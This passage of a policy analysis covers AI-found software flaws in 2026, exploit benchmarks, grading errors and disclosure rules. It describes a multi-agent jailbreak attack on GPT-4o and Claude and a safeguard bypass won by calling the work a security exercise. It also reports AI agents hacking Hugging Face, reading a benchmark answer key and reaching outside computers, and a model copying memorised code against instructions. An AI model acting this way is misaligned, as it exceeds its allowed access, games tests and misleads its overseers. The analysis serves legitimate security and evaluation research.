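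Anthropic said in May that the 90-day period had barely begun and that it expected many more patches soon, but its public ledger doesn't show them. The next table covers flaws of every severity, with May figures from the Cloud Security Alliance and later figures from VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation.

| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
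| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |

Even if all 217 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than one in seven of those flaws after more than five months. Between September and November, Anthropic's total grew each week by about 1,500 findings, while the ledger gained two fixes.

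VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, calls this "a staggering failure". That is too harsh on Glasswing as a whole, because the ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's open-source search and to leave out what partners such as Mozilla fixed themselves. The ledger also misses some open-source fixes. Garrity counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, and Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But even twice as many fixes would leave most of the reported flaws open.

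Some critics doubt the findings too. Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it would not document. The ledger has since made it possible to check part of the record, with mixed results. Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the findings it has checked are real. But when curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Curl is an unusually well-checked program, so a larger share of the reports on other projects may prove real.

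By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the company's response, a service called OSS Scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. Both approaches get warnings out faster, but they move the checking from a company with paid staff to volunteers, whose work was already the slowest step.

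Holding reports back until someone has checked them is also risky. In November, about 30,000 of Anthropic's findings were not yet in the public ledger. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, when they made up over a fifth of the findings listed. In some cases, Anthropic's own model may have reported the same flaw twice. But Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix these flaws while the reports were held back, and attackers with GLM-5.3 can look for them too.

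Duplicate reports also waste maintainers' time. The US government started a clearing house, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Matching reports centrally could save maintainers some of this time, but someone would still need to write the fixes.

### Organisations that patch slowly

Nobody has published a figure for the last step, installation, which depends mostly on organisations that never had access to Mythos Preview. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls many of them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few or no security staff and install updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

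Murphy and Stone think that neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble. There were always more vulnerable firms than skilled criminals, so a firm that didn't stand out was fairly safe. Suppose attacking a clinic takes $5,000 of an expert's time and has a one in ten chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The attack would earn $2,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500, even though the clinic's defences are no worse.

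AI also shortens the time between the release of a fix and an attack, so a clinic that catches up with today's best practice may still be too slow. Murphy and Stone's paper is a forecast written before Mythos Preview existed, but organizations are still slow to install fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch* (2026) attributes the finding in its title to Moody's, the credit-rating company. Three months is most of the head start that Glasswing's first partners had.

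### Black October

So many serious flaws became public in the third week of October that people began to call the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of flaws and incidents, including Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat.

The most alarming case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did.

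One of the two flaws had been known since a security audit in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's security team decides by consensus, and its members feared that every possible fix would break other programs. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. An outside review by AI companies in August 2026 made the danger clear.

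The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced the repairs on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. For this older flaw, AI contributed mainly by showing people that a known problem was urgent. Even then the repair took about two months, which is less surprising given who had to do it. A week before the announcement, Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) described a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before reaching a verdict.

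Attackers moved faster. On 25 October, four days after the repair, the Israeli security company Dream saw an intruder combine PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take complete control of 25 servers, three of which belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The intruder had found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, got version details from 5,000 of them, and narrowed the list to 240 in four countries.

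The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, but the four new PHP releases covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. The firewalls' owners therefore had to wait for the manufacturer to provide a fix, just as the clinic in the invoice example had to wait for the booking-system firm.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that Dream found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on the intruder's machines, along with an attack tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. This nearly traces the attack to open models, but both Chinese model families are also available as hosted services, and Dream's findings don't show whether the intruder had downloaded any weights. Dream suspects a group linked to China, and such a group would probably have had alternatives to open models.

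Other attackers used PHP2Shell to steal password data and two-factor secrets from a European government body, and there were signs that AI agents had done some of the work (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026). GitLab, which many developers use to store and manage code, had two critical flaws. One had been present in 12 years of releases (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Attackers used the other against Alpine Linux, a volunteer project (Arghire, *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, 2026).

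### How repairs helped GLM-5.3 attack Firefox

Attackers can learn where a flaw was from every repair that a defender publishes, so a programme that produces hundreds of repairs also gives them hundreds of clues. In the Firefox experiment described earlier, GLM-5.3 used repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

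GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version and once needed only 12. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page. This goes further than Anthropic's June experiment with Mythos Preview, which covered only Firefox's JavaScript engine.

GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, because the unshipped repairs alone did not get it past Firefox's other protections in the most recent versions. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so the next attack should be harder. The usual figure of $1,000 per attack leaves out more than $100,000 the researchers spent on preparation and early tests. They spent about as much on Chrome without ever breaking in.

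The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. Hosting therefore protects people only if the host checks for abuse. When weights are public, any company can host the model, and an attacker can choose a host that doesn't check for abuse.

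Even Firefox's weekly updates leave an attacker more time than GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship. This would deny attackers the clue that a public repair gives them, and users would lose nothing, but it is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors normally work in public. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

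### Lambert's prediction

In early October, before the wave of flaws, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. Others had predicted much worse, including Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

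On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He still expected people to muddle through, and pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit has to get victims to visit a web page before the exploit can do harm.

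GLM-5.3 did not cause an immediate disaster, as Lambert says, but this is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because Mozilla, Cloudflare and others had spent more than four months repairing their software before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If September was quiet partly because of those repairs, the restriction did some of what its supporters wanted. Repairs can't explain why most open-source projects escaped serious attacks, since their maintainers had fixed so few of the reported flaws. For those projects, Lambert's explanation that finding a flaw is only one step in doing harm seems more likely.

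A month was also a short time to wait, because attackers had to obtain suitable computers or a lenient host, learn to use the model and choose targets. October was worse than September, but two months are too few to establish a trend.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can say how many attacks GLM-5.3 made possible. Its weights became available everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group of countries or companies whose attackers lacked access to it. Many victims don't report attacks, and those who do rarely know which model the attacker used. A provider can sometimes detect and count misuse of its own service, but it has no record of what people do with downloaded weights. A lack of traced attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open models than for hosted ones.

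Counting disclosed flaws doesn't solve the problem, because defenders use the same models as attackers. The PHP2Shell repairs came out after AI companies had reviewed the code for PHP, and the statistics count them as two more critical flaws. Lambert suggests that October's strain on security teams was partly the system working as it should. A rise in disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are succeeding, even though each disclosure also gives attackers something to try on unpatched machines.

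VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is a more relevant measure. Of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two by November. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 1.3 per cent of AI-discovered flaws in general. At that rate, they would have exploited about six of the 442. Perhaps users installed the fixes in time, the flaws were hard to exploit, or the difference is due to chance.

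Glasswing allows a better test. Researchers could compare attacks on software from the April partners with attacks on software from the June members, who had less time. The two groups make different kinds of product, so it would be fairer to compare flaws a partner repaired before GLM-5.3's release with similar flaws the same partner repaired afterwards. That would require partners to share their records, which they have little reason to do.

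In late October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, withholding a model's weights would have made no difference to this theft, though some tallies will probably count it as a harm from AI.

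### GPT-6 Cyber and the next head start

By November all three leading American laboratories were giving vetted defenders more access than they gave the public. Google's Fairwind programme offered its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on security work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offered two levels of access, Red for simulated attacks and Blue for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and investigating incidents. In July, hosted models had refused to do incident investigation for Hugging Face. A company that joins Blue before an attack may avoid such refusals, but one that applies during an attack still has to wait for approval.

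On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of the year, and at first limited it to a few approved Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws there about six months earlier. The researchers also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, 588 of them new. That was more than five times the number exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits require ordinary access to a machine first, so they are more useful for extending a break-in than for starting one.

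These results support the earlier worry that defenders will need a new head start with each better model. Some of Firefox's 81 flaws may be in code written since the spring, but Mythos Preview clearly did not find everything an AI model could find. If open models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have something like GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027.

Large software makers are at least repairing more flaws. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* from late November lists 204 repairs for Chrome and 318 across the products of Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and code. Chrome installs updates automatically on most people's computers, but companies that run Atlassian's products on their own servers have to install the updates themselves.

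## Publishing attack methods and evaluation details

A developer that withholds a model still has to decide what to tell people about it. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders had to judge the decision mostly by the company's own examples. Cheng and colleagues explain that no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure the model. According to Epoch AI, comparisons with GPT-5.5 were confusing because both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests people used. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May and showed the gap between the two models.

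Those tests helped the public judge a restriction, but they also contain hundreds of real flaws, inputs that trigger them, and software that confirms when an attack has worked. Whether to publish such material is a separate question from whether to publish a model, and the answer depends on the part of the test.

### The parts of an evaluation report

| Part | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What an outside checker gains |
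|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | A hint about which model to seek | A sense of how urgent repairs are | A claim to compare with others |
| Task design | Some idea of which steps models find hard | Evidence about which defences hold | A way to judge whether the test measures the danger |
| Test questions and answers | Possibly a list of promising methods, or training material | A test to run on other models | A chance to find faulty questions |
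| Prompts and tools | Possibly a working attack system | The same system, to use on their own code | The means to repeat the test |
| Raw outputs | Possibly finished exploits or instructions | Examples of misuse to watch for | Proof that the "successes" were real |

Checkers gain most from the last two rows, but attackers are also most likely to find something they can use there. The danger varies a good deal within each row.

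Most prompts are harmless, and small differences between them can change a score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai that only tells it how to lay out its answer. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave models occasional reminders during a test. GPT-5.5 then reached an intermediate stage of attack on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Readers need such details to interpret a score, and publishing them teaches criminals almost nothing.

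Some tools, however, are dangerous capabilities in themselves. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, which automatically redesigns the software around a model, known as a harness or scaffold. AgentFlow used an open-weight model and a large computing cluster for a week and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The makers of a harness that can find such flaws have as much reason to restrict it as a laboratory has to restrict a model.

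### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Lee and Brumley published the code, ready-made test environments and full prompt for ExploitBench, the test of 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI ran on Chinese models. They also published transcripts of every publicly available model they tested. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 898 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and 161 other software projects. Each task gives a model a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and asks it to gain enough control to read a secret file.

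Software makers had patched all these flaws, and the details came from public databases. An attacker could still exploit the flaws against people who haven't installed the patches, but could have found them without either benchmark.

The automatic grader may be more useful to a well-funded attacker than the flaws are. Lee and Brumley point out that developers increasingly train models on such tests, rewarding each success. Their grader suits this because it gives the same result every time and is hard to cheat. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's exploit-building by a similar method, though there is no evidence that it used either benchmark. But forty-one flaws are not many to train on, and a laboratory able to train a model could write its own grader. Using the published one would save the laboratory a few months at most, and the grader is no use to an opportunist.

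Publishing the evaluation details gave defenders useful evidence about standard protections. Wang and colleagues first ran the models with these protections switched off, then repeated the successful attacks with them on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, so the protections stopped about 70 per cent of its exploits. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes the targets as having real-world security measures and doesn't mention that the main scores came from runs without the standard ones. Readers can find this out only because Wang and colleagues published the task design.

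They also counted successes in two ways. Mythos Preview read the secret file in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, a lead of 8 per cent. But the models often broke in through a different flaw from the one they were given. When only attacks on the intended flaw were counted, the totals were 157 and 120, a lead of 31 per cent. A developer that published only one count could choose the one more favourable to it.

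Those unplanned break-ins are a good reason to delay publishing raw outputs. A transcript may contain an unreported flaw, so Wang and colleagues say they will withhold any new flaw until the affected product's maker has fixed it or 90 days have passed.

The results that mattered most to the debate about withholding are the hardest to check. Lee and Brumley's public transcripts leave out Mythos Preview, which was not a public model. They write that they ran all the experiments alone, but Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent Lee and Brumley the results and transcripts to verify. The verification seems to have been serious. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the Mythos transcripts one by one. Still, someone who read only Lee and Brumley's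 paper would not know that Anthropic had run the tests of its own model.

Publication also makes a test less reliable. Wang and colleagues thought models were unlikely to have memorised the answers to ExploitGym because few complete solutions were public. An unofficial Hugging Face upload, *ExploitGym answers*, now offers what it describes as a complete set, with a warning that any model exposed to it can no longer be tested fairly. Keeping answers private doesn't always protect them. In July, OpenAI's models read the ExploitGym answer key in Hugging Face's database, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the models had also reached computers linked to the project behind the benchmark.

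### Errors that a score can hide

Riegler and colleagues show that a headline score can be badly misleading. In their first experiment, they used five copies of a very small open model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to try to persuade GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to give harmful help. The copies shared a memory of what had worked and refined their attempts over 15 rounds, which produced 225 attacks on each target across three harmful tasks. Each target's answers were graded by the other company's model.

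The automatic grader marked Claude as compromised in 40 per cent of attacks. One of the researchers then read all 90 of those answers and found nothing that would help anyone do harm. Claude had often refused in a neatly structured reply, which the grader misclassified as compliance because of its structure.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the automatic grader counted as successful | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
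| Of these, answers a person judged usable for harm | 103 | 0 |
| Harmful answers as a share of all attacks | 45.8% | 0% |

A buyer who rejected any model with a failure rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both, although only one had given dangerous help.

In the manual check, one person read each answer once and did not record the individual decisions, so nobody can measure whether a second reader would have agreed. The check also skipped answers that the grader had scored as failures, some of which might have been harmful. As a test, the researchers applied a published scoring guide with three other automatic graders. The two that scored every answer rated 43 to 44 per cent of GPT-4o's answers harmful, and 5 to 12 per cent of Claude's. The third refused to score 51 answers but ranked the models in the same order. The large difference between the models is therefore well supported,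 but the exact zero depends on what one reader counted as harmful. Both models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The second experiment tested how much of a system's success comes from the model. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws. With hand-built search patterns, prepared test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, the same small model found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, it could not trigger any of them. It pointed to two of the faulty lines and named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

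The researchers had used these nine flaws to adjust their tools over five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on other software. The difference between the two set-ups is more informative, because the model and the program stayed the same. The researchers also cite a comparison in which one model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of a set of programming tasks, depending on the harness. A government that restricts a model because of such a score may be restricting the wrong component.

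An early version of their own test also mistakenly gave a perfect score, because the program that collected the answers was reading the names of the flaws from comments in the source code. They found and reported the error, but a reader who saw only "100 per cent" would have had no reason to suspect it.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to find with access to the raw outputs. Suppose an outsider had read ten of Claude's 90 supposed failures, chosen at random. If at least half of the 90 had been harmful, the chance that all ten were harmless would have been less than one in a thousand. Outsiders can't check a secret test this way, and the developer may not check either if it got the score it expected.

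Automatic grading can work well if people check it. In ExploitGym, two AI graders decided whether a model had used the intended flaw. Human experts labelled 58 cases; one grader agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. The less accurate grader, a Claude model, was the only one used for Anthropic's own runs. Both its errors were among the 28 cases in which the tested model had used a different flaw. At two errors in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which hardly matters. Readers can work this out because Wang and colleagues published the check.

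The choice of test can mislead as much as the grading. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's private test set. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from the public ExploitBench, which ask for working exploits without stating a criminal purpose. The private result alone would have made the model's safeguards look far better than they were.

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and reached the right answers. Grading only the answers would have counted this as a success.

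Riegler and colleagues considered restricting their attack framework to approved users but decided to publish it. They argue that others could rebuild it from the paper, and that restricting access would mostly exclude poorly funded defenders and regulators. They withhold only the text of answers they judged harmful, which researchers can request. This seems like the right choice, because outsiders can check the surprising result, that Claude's "failures" were harmless, without seeing anything dangerous.

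### Biological tests

A correct answer to a question about growing a dangerous virus can itself be harmful, and no later fix will make it safe. Test makers in biology therefore publish less. CAISI describes its private biology test in two sentences. According to that description, the test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

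Others publish part of the material. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (2024) contains 3,668 public multiple-choice questions, with sensitive ones removed before release. The questions test knowledge related to weapons, but not how to make one. That makes them safe to share but less informative, since a model could know the textbook facts and still be little help in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical laboratory problems, which are closer to what a novice would need help with, and its 322 questions are shared only with selected developers and researchers.

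Private test questions may contain mistakes that outsiders cannot find. FutureHouse, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge. The exam's makers put the figure nearer 18 per cent after their own review. If a private weapons test had a similar error rate, a model could lose marks for correct answers, and its developer might wrongly conclude that it was safe to release.

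Showing the questions to a few vetted biologists would catch many of these errors at little risk. But the developer shouldn't choose which questions they see, because it could pick the best ones.

### Proving a secret without revealing it

Hash commitments are a way around this problem. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to find two files with the same fingerprint. The fingerprints that Anthropic posted in April for Mythos Preview's unpublished flaws work this way.

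The idea is much older than computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, and two years later he gave the Latin sentence they spelled, which let him prove he had known the law first.

A short message needs extra protection, because an attacker can guess it. Suppose a finder commits only to the number of the faulty line in a program of 1.5 million lines. An attacker who can compute a billion fingerprints a second could try every line in under two thousandths of a second. The finder therefore adds a long random number *r* to the message *m* and publishes

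*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

where *H* is the hash function. If *r* has 128 bits, trying every value is as hopeless as trying every 128-bit encryption key. The finder reveals *r* and *m* together later.

A commitment proves that the finder had a particular document by a particular date, but not that the flaw is real or that the finder told the people who could repair it. Someone could post fingerprints of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ten that turned out to be right. To prevent this, finders should say in advance when they will reveal every document, including the mistaken ones. Defenders gain nothing from a fingerprint until the finder reveals the document, so it can't replace private notice.

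A biology laboratory could use the same method for its tests. Before testing a model, it would publish a separate fingerprint for each of, say, 300 questions and their answers. An outside body would then draw 30 at random and show them to vetted reviewers, while the other 270 stayed secret. The reviewers could confirm that the laboratory hadn't replaced any of the 30. If a tenth of the 300 answers were wrong, the reviewers would have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none of the wrong ones.

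### When safeguards fail

Researchers who bypass a hosted model's safeguards can tell the provider privately and publish later, as they would with a software flaw. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that a simple request made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

The comparison with software has limits. One method often works on several companies' models, so telling a single provider may leave the others exposed. Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open model, so reporting an attack on one privately mainly helps its developer, for the next version, and companies that host the model.

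*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Providers would accept reports about a wide range of faults and promise not to sue people who had followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every company it might affect. Sharing reports this way would deal with attack methods that work on many models, but it would also reveal a working method to more people before anyone had blocked it. A coordinator could reduce that risk by first sending each company a test to run on its own model, then sending the details only if the model failed.

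People also disagree about which failures are serious, as the dispute behind the June directive showed. Riegler and colleagues describe a draft scale that Anthropic proposed in July. It rates a bypass from 0 to 4 according to how much capability it unlocks, what range of tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A bypass scores zero if a public tool can produce the same result in a similar set-up, in reasonable time and without extra expert help. Amazon's technique would probably score close to zero, since weaker public models produced the same results.

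Measuring against public tools is sensible, but it means a bypass's severity score can fall even if the model's safeguards have not improved. Scores for some bypasses of closed models would have fallen as soon as Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The score is therefore useful for deciding how urgently to respond to a bypass, but a poor measure of whether a company's safeguards work. Anthropic is also developing the scale with its own Glasswing partners, so an independent body would need to take it over before anyone used it to decide whether a company had broken a rule.

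### What developers have to report

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed reporting standard for biology and chemistry, but it is voluntary. Developers who follow it explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, what they did to get the model's best performance, how the model and a human comparison group performed, and what they concluded. They also give an example question and say how they checked any automatic grader. They can leave out hazardous details if they disclose the omission. A developer that followed STREAM would have had to look for the kind of grading error that Riegler and colleagues found, and could have done so without publishing any dangerous answers.

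California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law's weakness is that the same rule covers dangerous details and commercially awkward ones, so a reader who sees "removed for security reasons" can't tell which kind was removed.

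The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI handles this better. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They also publish a summary, which may omit material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

Five samples can reveal a high error rate but will usually miss a low one. In Riegler and colleagues' experiment, the grader misgraded 40 per cent of Claude's answers, so five random answers would have included at least one misgraded answer 92 per cent of the time. If the grader had misgraded only 5 per cent, that chance would have been 23 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a decision to release a dangerous model depends on a narrow margin.

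Outside evaluators can look more closely than either set of rules requires, but usually on terms the developer sets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they produced 91 pages, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

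Communication with METR later became part of a dispute inside OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Such a dispute would be easier to judge if written terms, agreed before the work begins and made public, listed what staff may tell an evaluator.
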